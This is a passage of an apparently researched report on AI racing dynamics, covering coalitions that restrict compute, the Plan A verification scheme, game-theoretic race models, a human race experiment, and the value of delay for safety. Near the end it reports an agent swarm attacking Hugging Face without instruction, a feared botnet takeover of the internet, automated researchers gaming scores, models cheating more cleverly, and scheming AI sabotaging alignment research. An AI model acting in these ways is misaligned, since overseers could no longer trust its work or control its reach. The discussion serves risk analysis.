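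Some evidence suggests that lagging developers could advance without a leader to follow. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July as a sign that China can close a gap quickly even after American companies pull ahead. But the article also notes that the model may reflect American technology, through distillation and smuggled chips, so the release doesn't show how fast Moonshot would have advanced with no one ahead of it.

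Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2040*, now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China. The evidence supports the direction of this effect, but how many months it would add is still a guess.

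### Coalitions counted by computing power

Companies can pull ahead or fall behind within weeks, so an agreement might work better if it covered the chips they all need. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Together the two countries could therefore restrict about 82% of it, whichever companies were ahead.

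The AI Futures Project has the most detailed plan of this kind. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, with six authors including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look*. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. Other countries with major AI programmes or a role in chipmaking eventually join. Each country regulates its own companies, and all the countries can check what the others are doing.

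Two claims support the idea that this would work. The first is that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The second is that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with projects run in the open. The verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

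The 99% is the share that governments could inspect if they all took part. It is not an estimate of what any restriction covers today, or of what the first two countries to sign could cover by themselves. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a similar figure of 98.5% for the share of chips the plan would track. It also assumes that engineers would need one or two years to develop the verification technology, and that it would be about ten years before anyone could build up computing power that nobody can track.

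A further assumption is that dangerous AI needs specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this by noting that an H100 costs about $40,000, far more than a laptop or a phone. Combining hundreds of smaller chips would be much less useful than their raw speed suggests, because of slow connections and limited memory. Some products fall in between, though. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, to run AI. The cards fall just under the limits in the export rules, so a treaty that copied those limits would not cover them.

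#### How much a covert project could do

The Plan A team estimates that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could probably divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A commenter on the team's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes this estimate and gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A reply adds that this does not account for the chance of detection.

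That is a small share of a very large total. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and 1.5 million is about 94,000 times as many. Getting that many chips would also take far more smuggling than anyone has uncovered. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, which would be 75,000 H100s at $40,000 each. But a government could get many more chips than a smuggler if, before the inspectors arrived, it diverted chips it had bought legally.

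What the covert project could do with its chips depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose that when the deal begins, a dangerous system would take all the AI computing power in the world, and the covert project has 1% of it and can't get more. The project would have to wait until algorithms were 100 times as efficient. At Ho and colleagues' rate, with the computing power needed halving every eight months, that would take almost four and a half years. Their full range gives a wait of just under three years to nearly eight.

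Delaying the project for ten years would require a halving time of about 18 months, longer than any in their range. A less demanding system would be harder to delay. If the system initially required only a tenth of the world's computing power, the covert project could build it in a little over two years with an eight-month halving time.

The calculation also assumes that the project can't add chips, whereas followers in the open market can and catch up faster. A 16-fold disadvantage in computing power is four doublings, which would take 32 months to make up through better algorithms alone. Researchers estimate that America's 16-fold advantage gives it a lead of only 13 months, presumably because Chinese companies keep adding chips while the algorithms improve. A covert project that found a steady supply of chips after the deal began would be in a similar position.

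Plan A would slow algorithmic progress by limiting research on more efficient methods, while letting legal data centres keep growing. It argues that it is safer for legal projects to progress by adding chips, because ideas leak to covert projects and chips don't. A covert project's share of the world's computing power would then shrink each year, and the project would fall further behind.

A covert AI project that lags behind legal ones may still be dangerous. If its system could cause a catastrophe only by outperforming legal systems, keeping it several years behind might be enough to prevent one. But if any superintelligence built with current methods would be fatal, as MIRI expects, the existence of better-equipped projects elsewhere makes little difference. The plan then has to keep the covert project below the dangerous level of capability, however far behind the others it is, and adding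 legal data centres doesn't help with that.

#### Objections to the plan

Several commenters on *AI 2040* think the plan focuses too much on data centres and too little on ideas. One expects researchers to find and publish a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI. Such a method may well exist, since the human brain needs far less than a data centre. The commenter wants governments to license AI researchers and punish them for sharing advanced techniques, as they do with nuclear weapons research.

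Plan A would instead require companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check their safety work and no company or government can hide what it is building. But this would also give covert projects the new methods. One reply in defense of the plan is that secrecy would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe.

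If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the commenter suggests, both governments would learn of the efficient method, and either could then use it without the other knowing. Another participant in the discussion raised this problem and asked how the deal could survive it. The commenter mostly answered that keeping the method secret would gain time.

Other readers doubt that a small laboratory is likely to make such a discovery. One estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power, either to find the improvement or to benefit from it. If so, a covert project would gain much less from published research than the eight-month halving time implies. Researchers could study this question now by checking how much recent improvements help at small scale.

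Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI progress could accelerate, objects to the growing data centres, which he calls "dry tinder". They serve customers while the deal lasts, but if it collapsed, their owners could quickly turn them to AI research, and progress would be much faster than if nobody had signed. This is a larger version of the compute overhang, and it follows from the same feature that keeps covert projects behind.

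The proposed remedy is to make the growth reversible. If the deal broke down, countries would destroy the data centres they had built since it began, which would return everyone to roughly where they started. This works only if each side believes the other will destroy its new data centres just after trust has failed. One alternative would limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave fewer chips available for a race if the deal collapsed, but a covert project with a fixed stock of chips would hold a larger share of the total, and its algorithms would keep improving.

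A critique also titled *AI 2040* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power, but has no real procedure for deciding what to do about what they see. For example, if an inspector finds a data centre using more electricity than its owner declared, somebody has to decide whether that is a violation and whether it justifies ending the agreement.

Members of the Plan A team disagreed about covert projects while writing, and they say they are still very uncertain. They are much more worried about such projects if the deal starts late, when AI systems are already doing most of the research, because a small number of chips could then achieve a lot. In their scenario, the deal starts a year before companies can fully automate AI coding. Semafor's columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale, and the team puts the chance that governments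 adopt anything like it at 5% to 20%.

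## How rivals respond in models and experiments

When one developer slows down, its rivals might slow down too because they have one fewer competitor, or speed up because they have a better chance of winning. Most of the evidence on this comes from formal models and one experiment in which people played a simplified AI race.

The most direct calculation is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same model of AI progress to a single lab.

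### Three labs and one prize

Gan's model has three equally capable labs, each developing its own AI. The model starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Safety research always gets 5%, and each lab decides once what share goes to research on stronger models. A lab that devotes 50% to this research gets from the model's starting point to its end point in 18 months.

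A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' prospects. Part of the danger comes from having a capable model at all, and part from training a stronger one with unknown properties. Safety research reduces both. After a year of it, the hazard at every later capability level is about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at risk from the models it already has. With Gan's inputs, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

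If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps some value as a business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times that value. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive at the same time.

### Why racing labs won't wait

If the three labs are level and one of them arrives a month later, it loses 0.25% of its expected earnings because the money comes later, and about another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Its own AI becomes less dangerous but its rivals' AIs don't, so the total hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three labs waited.

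The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by everyone would lower cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Gan writes a reduction of 0.01 in hazard as 1%.) With *N* labs and a monthly discount rate *r*, the general formula for this hurdle is:

hurdle in a race = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

hurdle under a common rule = *r* = 0.25%

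Here κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, set at one half. Under a common rule, all labs wait together, so none loses ground and the full reduction in hazard counts. A month's delay is then worthwhile even if it brings only 1/33 of the safety benefit that a racing lab would require.

In the model, delay is worth more when labs are moving faster. Each lab speeds up until the benefit of one more month's delay equals its hurdle. In the race, this happens when labs spend 50% of their computing power on stronger models. Under the common rule, it happens at 0.06%, and development takes 69 months instead of 18. Labs wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to stay at the slower pace, because each would gain by breaking it.

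Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% and then chose κ to produce that result. The 8.3% therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, if the rest of the model is right. It isn't a measurement of how competitive the industry is.

Gan also asks how much of the race comes from the prize and how much from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, the labs would cut their research to 0.33% without any restriction, and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would bring. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger from its own AI, while the prize still rewarded speed, research would fall to 3.1% and risk to 33%. Removing the prize's effect after that would account for only 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the prize's effect accounts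 for 65% of the reduction, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

Under a partial restriction, rivals would slow down of their own accord if they had less to gain from speed. In Gan's example of complete openness, every lab publishes its discoveries at once, so nobody can get ahead, and each lab's research makes everyone's AI more dangerous. Labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

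### What one lab in three achieves

Now suppose one lab commits to a lower level of research and the other two choose their best response. Gan reports the results for three levels of restraint:

| Restrained lab's research | Rivals' research | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
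| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

According to the abstract, one lab's restraint "achieves much less than a common rule". This is true, but the restraint covers only one lab in three, so a proportional effect would be only 33%. The 27% in the first row is about four-fifths of that, much closer to a proportional effect than to none.

The paper doesn't split the 27% into the lab's own effect and its rivals' response, but its figures are enough to do so. A risk of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or 0.462 for each lab. Under the common rule, the total is only 0.060, or 0.020 for each lab. Gan assumes that the labs' hazards add together, so if one lab restrains itself and the other two carry on as before, the total is 0.462 + 0.462 + 0.020 = 0.944. This removes a third of the hazard that the common rule would remove.

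A hazard of 0.944 gives a 61% probability of catastrophe. One lab's restraint therefore removes about 14 of the 69 percentage points that the common rule would remove, or 20% of the full gain. That share is below one third entirely because of saturation, since the two remaining labs are dangerous enough to make a catastrophe likely anyway.

The rivals' response then lowers the risk from 61% to 57% and raises the share of the common rule's risk reduction that one lab's restraint achieves to 27%. If risk is measured as hazard instead of probability, the share is about 41%, which is better than proportional.

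The rivals' slowdown adds so little because their computing power keeps growing. Cutting research from 50% to 35% delays their finish by only about two months, from month 18 to month 20, and lowers their own hazard by little more than a tenth.

The other two labs slow down because the restrained lab is so far behind that they are effectively competing only with each other. A month's head start changes the odds more with two competitors than with three, which gives each lab a reason to speed up. But each also now expects to win half the time instead of a third, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. With Gan's payoffs, the second effect outweighs the first, and the hurdle for accepting a month's delay falls from about 8.3% to about 7.5%.

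Saturation matters much less if AI is less dangerous. In Gan's lower case, racing carries a 25% risk and a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If one lab adopted the common pace and its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall to about 18.5%, which is 31% of the full reduction. If a second lab joined, the share would rise to about 64%. In the 75% case, two of the three labs would achieve only about 51% if the third didn't react.

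### When rivals speed up instead

A rival's response depends partly on how large the prize (Π) is compared with the value a lab keeps without winning (*B*). In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller.

With three labs, rivals slow down in response to a small restraint only if the prize is more than 3 times as valuable as a lab's business without it. Gan's inputs put this ratio at exactly 3, so a very small restraint gets no response, although a large one makes rivals slow down. With five labs, the ratio would have to exceed 15, because each lab wins only a fifth of the time and so has less to protect and more to gain from a better chance.

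In this model, one lab's restraint would reduce risk even if its rivals responded with great hostility. Suppose one lab adopts the common pace and both rivals increase their research to 95%, the most they can do while keeping 5% for safety. The total hazard would be about 1.14 and the risk about 68%. The restraint would still achieve roughly 10% of the full gain, because removing a third of the original danger outweighs the increase at the other two labs.

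Rivals might also speed up because AI has become safer. If safety research were 25% more productive at every lab, risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed. But they would respond by increasing their research from 50% to 61%, so risk would fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement would be lost. Something similar might happen if an abstaining developer put its resources into safety research and shared the results with its rivals, although Gan doesn't model that case.

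### What the three-lab model cannot settle

The result doesn't test the all-or-nothing view, because Gan assumes that each lab adds its own danger. If all the labs would fail for the same reason, one lab's restraint could achieve almost nothing, however its rivals responded. The model can't properly test the worry about careless rivals either, because its labs are equally careful and it makes no difference which one falls behind.

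The inputs are also illustrative. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 50% research share is an assumption. If the race at full speed took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make labs choose a 50% share. If κ stayed the same and the race took 9 or 12 months, labs would choose a 95% share.

No other researcher has reported repeating the calculation. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. The 27% figure is best read as an example of how the forces can combine.

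Gan's model also assumes that each lab chooses a level of research and keeps to it, whereas a real company could pause for a month, watch its rivals and start again if they carried on.

### A race in which rivals watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and can see each other's progress. Safety improves at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. A catastrophe, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the more capable firm's AI exceeds what current safety methods can handle. The risk can then grow as the AI moves further ahead of safety.

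The firms can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety does. Whether they will depends on how dangerous racing is:

- When the hazard is low, they race. Each firm would rather accept the danger than give up faster growth.
- When it is intermediate, they might both race or both pace. Either outcome can last, because each firm does best by matching what it expects from the other.
- When it is high, both firms can keep pacing, and permanent racing is no longer stable. A leader would slow down for a while even if its rival raced on.

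The cutoffs between these cases are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of a firm's top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with those values and a hazard of 0.9, near the top of the intermediate range. The leader has a small lead and has just reached the limit of what is safe. It slows to the pace of safety while the follower catches up. If the follower also slows down, both firms stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and then has to race from a level position. That outcome is worth 0.3396 to the leader in the model's measure of profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. A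 firm that cares only about profit will therefore race, even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

The same slowdown can therefore achieve the full gain or very little of it, depending on whether the rival joins in. In this model the danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a leader that slows down alone gains only a little time, whereas in Gan's model it removes a separate source of danger. The expected share of the full gain is roughly the probability that the rival also slows down.

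In Gan's model, high danger makes one lab's restraint less valuable because of saturation, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it makes a rival more willing to join. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should therefore expect little from a company that slows down alone, but has more reason to hope that the others will slow down too. That hope depends on the rivals also believing that the danger is high.

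Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to maintain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to it. But even when safety improves almost as fast as firms can advance, both firms may keep racing at some levels of danger because each expects the other to.

#### Hidden progress

A firm can respond to its rival only if it can see what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its AI some time later. Suppose deployment takes six months and the firms have agreed to advance at half speed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

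At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. At high levels it can last however long the delay is, and at low levels it can't last at all. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting on AI systems before deployment. A company might gain by committing to let them in, since its rival would have less reason to fear a secret race. Confirmation also matters when a company pauses alone and hopes others will follow, because its rivals have less reason to stop if nobody can confirm that it has.

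The model has only two firms, and both know exactly how quickly safety is improving and care only about profit. They would pace more readily if they gave some weight to the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. In the intermediate range, the model doesn't predict whether they will race or pace, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a real company's restraint is to spread.

### How more competitors change the race

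An earlier model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), showed how the value of building advanced AI first can lead developers to give up safety. Developers in the model make their decisions only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint.

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulated teams learn by copying the most successful strategies. A safe team takes precautions and advances at normal speed. An unsafe team skips them and, in the main example, advances 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings.

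Suppose the prize for finishing first is so large that nothing else matters. Two safe teams get half each. A safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, while the unsafe team takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which counts as 1.5 prizes in the model. Two unsafe teams get 0.75 each. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, it averages 0.25 by being safe and 1.125 by being unsafe, before allowing for setbacks. Being safe is the better choice only if the chance of a setback is above 78%.

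But when that chance is above 33%, the teams would be better off if they were all safe. Between 33% and 78%, they learn to be unsafe even though this leaves them worse off. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%. Han and colleagues say this is because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

Some simulated teams start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This strategy doesn't help when the race is short and the prize is large, because by the time they respond, the unsafe team is too far ahead to catch. In a much longer race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, the safe strategies do better.

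In the main version of the model, an unsafe team's setback hurts only that team. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hurt the other teams. The 78% and 94% limits for the short race don't change, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose.

These results show which teams win, but they don't measure how much danger remains. If four out of five teams are safe, the fifth may win, but there are still four fewer teams that could cause a disaster. The model therefore doesn't show that partial restriction fails to reduce risk. It does give a reason to expect partial restriction to be unstable, because the teams that hold back keep losing to the one that doesn't, and eventually copy it.

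Gan's model also suggests that labs race harder when there are more of them. With two labs, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay is 5.0%, each lab uses 11% of its computing power to develop stronger models, and the risk is 53%. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6%, the share of computing power used for stronger models reaches the 95% limit, and the risk is 81%. This comparison assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

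### How people behaved in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of ending it.

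The participant who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, or both shared it if they tied. But a winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum risk. The three groups had 97, 105 and 136 participants.

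Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%.

The design may partly explain this. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and one participant always chooses Safe. The other can win by choosing Unsafe once. If the maximum risk is 90%, that single choice carries a 10% risk, so the expected prize is 90 instead of the 50 from a tie. If the maximum risk is 60%, the expected prize is about 93. Participants who reasoned this way would have had almost the same incentive to choose Unsafe in both groups.

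The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two groups. Its results differed significantly from those groups' results, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption describes more Unsafe choices in the higher-risk groups, while the discussion describes fewer.

The main finding is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers hadn't planned as a test of their predictions. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, so someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after their opponent's Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

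The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. By contrast, among participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Falling behind may push some people to take risks, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so generally.

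If people tend to copy their opponent's last move, restraint might spread as well as recklessness. That would support the hope that one company's restraint makes its rivals more careful. Copying would also fit the intermediate case in Fudenberg and Koh, where each firm does best by matching the other. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results don't isolate the effect of one move on the next, since each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. For instance, two players who both began recklessly might continue that way without either copying the other.

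The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI company could destroy its rivals too. This gives rivals a reason to welcome the company's restraint that nobody had in this game. Participants could choose Safe in every round, but they had no way to promise this in advance. Researchers could test whether restraint spreads by randomly assigning some participants an opponent who has publicly committed to Safe and comparing those participants' choices with everyone else's.

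## What the gained time is worth

When a developer holds back and its rivals carry on, the first dangerous system may still arrive later, by two or seven months in the example with five developers. The delay lowers risk only if people use it to make that system safer.

### When safety can catch up

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, another of his 2025 essays, uses the same concept of a safety range as *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer that has gone beyond its safety range can return to it only if the range grows faster than the developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed.

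Suppose, on an invented scale, that a developer's AI has reached a capability of 60, but the developer can safely handle only 54. At full speed, capability rises by 3 points a month and the level the developer can safely handle rises by 1. If the developer slows capability growth to half a point a month and continues its safety work as before, the gap closes after a year. If it slows capability growth only to 2 points a month, the gap keeps growing.

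Even the smaller slowdown might help, though. Suppose systems can cause a catastrophe once they reach 90. At full speed the developer gets there in 10 months, with a safety range of 64. At 2 points a month it takes 15 months, and the range reaches 69. The system is still unsafe, but it exceeds the safety range by 21 points instead of 26. This benefit disappears if safety research depends so heavily on new models that it slows down by the same proportion. The range then grows by only two-thirds of a point a month and reaches just 64 by the time the dangerous system arrives.

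A commenter on *AI for AI safety* accepts the single scale of capability as a simplification but finds the safety range more dubious, because an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. Two equally capable systems could differ in their training or in what their developers let them do. A delay could therefore make a system safer without changing its capability, for instance by giving its developer time to restrict its access to other computers.

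### Two months, seven months and two years

To turn months into a probability, suppose that the risk is 75% with no delay, and that each month of safety work removes 8% of the remaining hazard. Gan's three-lab model has about the same rate, since a year of safety research there leaves about 36% of the hazard, and twelve monthly cuts of 8% leave 37%. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, so after a delay of *t* months:

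risk = 1 − e^(−1.386 × 0.92^*t*)

| Delay | Remaining hazard | Risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 75% | none |
| 2 months | 1.173 | 69% | 6 points |
| 7 months | 0.773 | 54% | 21 points |
| 24 months | 0.187 | 17% | 58 points |

In the five-developer example, the leader gained two months by abstaining alone, and the top three gained seven by abstaining together. If a common rule would remove the whole risk, the leader's delay provides about 8% of the rule's benefit and the top three's about 28%, well below the proportional figures of 20% and 60%. The 8% and 28% count only the delay and leave out any separate danger that the abstaining developers would have posed.

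The calculation also assumes that the safety work reaches whichever developer builds the dangerous system. If that developer is a rival that adopts only half of that work, its hazard falls by 4% a month, and seven months lower the risk to 65% instead of 54%.

### What people think the time would achieve

Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. The available figures are personal judgements, and the people who give them don't always mean the same thing by catastrophe.

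The best-known recent argument for more time is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

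He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", provided developers spent the time on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants time for interpretability (finding out what happens inside AI models), testing, and what he calls operational excellence. If the danger is 6 to 12 months away, an extra year would at least double the time left to prepare.

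Amodei doesn't say how large the risk is or how far it would fall. In the 8% example, an extra year would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Amodei has in mind a coordinated slowdown in which companies would keep their commercial position and the United States would keep its lead, so his estimate doesn't apply directly to a company that slows down alone.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

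One critic of an earlier Amodei essay put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. The critic lowered this to perhaps 20% if Anthropic were the leading company and had a three-month lead to spend on building AI more carefully. With two or three years spent well on safety, the critic thought the chance would be substantially lower. The three-month delay accounts for only part of the drop from 40% to 20%, because the 20% figure also assumes a relatively careful leader, and the critic called that case optimistic for Anthropic.

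Much longer delays don't bring the estimates close to zero. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo still gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the world follows the plan. He likens this to Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

His figure allows a rough comparison with the 8% example. If the risk without Plan A were 75%, the figure Gan took from the same group, ten years of work would have to remove only about 1.8% of the remaining hazard each month to bring the risk down to 15%. At that rate, the risk would still be a little above 70% after seven months and 59% after two years. The 1.8% isn't Kokotajlo's estimate of the rate, because the plan does much more than delay the date, and some of the remaining 15% may come from dangers that alignment research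 can't remove. But with a rate like this, someone could expect a great deal from a decade and very little from a few months.

### Whether a month now is worth a month later

Amodei used to see little point in slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment in order to control later systems seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models about what can go wrong.

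Published research gives some reason to think that safety researchers can do a lot without the latest models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* rated safety papers by how much they relied on capable AI. It found that 6.5% of the papers from 2023 depended on frontier models, falling to 1.9% in 2025. The share was higher, at 7.3%, among the most cited quarter of papers. A developer that capped its systems' capabilities could presumably continue most work of this kind.

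The count measures what researchers published, not whether their results will hold for dangerous systems, so it doesn't settle how useful early months are. Amodei could reply that we would still learn little about people from a large literature on bacteria. Many academics also can't study unreleased models, so their papers can't depend on those models.

The strongest argument for saving the time is that AI systems may later do much of the research. Developers would want to stop when their systems were capable enough to help but not yet too dangerous to use. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well Anthropic's Claude could do one part of this research. They gave it 10 alignment failures to mitigate, all measurable with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and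 jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its safeguards. Claude repeatedly proposed and tested training methods and data.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude, working as an automated researcher, found fixes for all 10 alignment failures without making the models less capable. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had worked on. The result on larger models matters for the value of a delay, because fixes that developers find during a pause have to keep working on the larger models they build afterwards.

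However, these failures could all be scored, and much of the danger may lie in failures that nobody knows how to score. In an earlier project on using weaker models to supervise the training of stronger ones, Anthropic found that automated researchers sometimes raised their scores in unintended ways. It concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good measurements. Christiano also reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

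A misaligned AI could also do bad research on purpose. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, another of Carlsmith's essays, discusses this as a form of scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and works against its developers. Carlsmith still thinks automated researchers could help, particularly by running huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate AI and detect scheming. People can check an experiment's results more easily than they can judge a theory.

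Suppose AI later doubles the speed of safety research, so that a month removes about 16% of the remaining hazard instead of 8%. Seven months would then lower the risk from 75% to 34%, compared with 54% at the old speed. But if AI also doubles the speed of capabilities research, a rival that would have needed seven months to catch up needs only three and a half. In that time the risk falls to 53%, about the same as after seven months at the old speed.

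Late time therefore has an advantage only if AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. If it does the opposite, the safety range falls further behind, and Carlsmith argues that developers would need a great deal of restraint to compensate. The critic who gave the 40% estimate has a similar worry about relying on a lead in computing power. A country with five or ten times its adversary's computing power could put most of it into safety and still match the adversary on capabilities. But if automated research has greatly sped up progress by then, the country might gain only a moderate amount of time.

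Opinions differ widely on how much late work could help. One participant in a forum discussion guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine learning research, done very well at the right moment, could cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the methods would tend to work or fail together.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour waiting. They would have the US government decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Past that point, they would want companies to have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether even this would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly.

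Christiano thinks that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply when it matters most. AI can't easily speed up much of this preparation, because officials still have to negotiate rules and companies have to show that they can follow them. An early delay might do little for alignment research but a lot to make a later, longer delay possible. Someone would have to do the preparation, though, and a single company's pause doesn't ensure that anyone will.

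### If the problem takes many years

*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* shares Yudkowsky's view that a few months would achieve little because the problem could take decades. It grants that more realistic models and more researchers make some kinds of work easier, but argues that other kinds need one person to think deeply and bring many ideas together, which has historically taken decades. Companies now look for visible faults, try obvious solutions and repeat the process on the next generation of models. This could stop working once AI improves itself rapidly, and a short pause would give them only a few more rounds.

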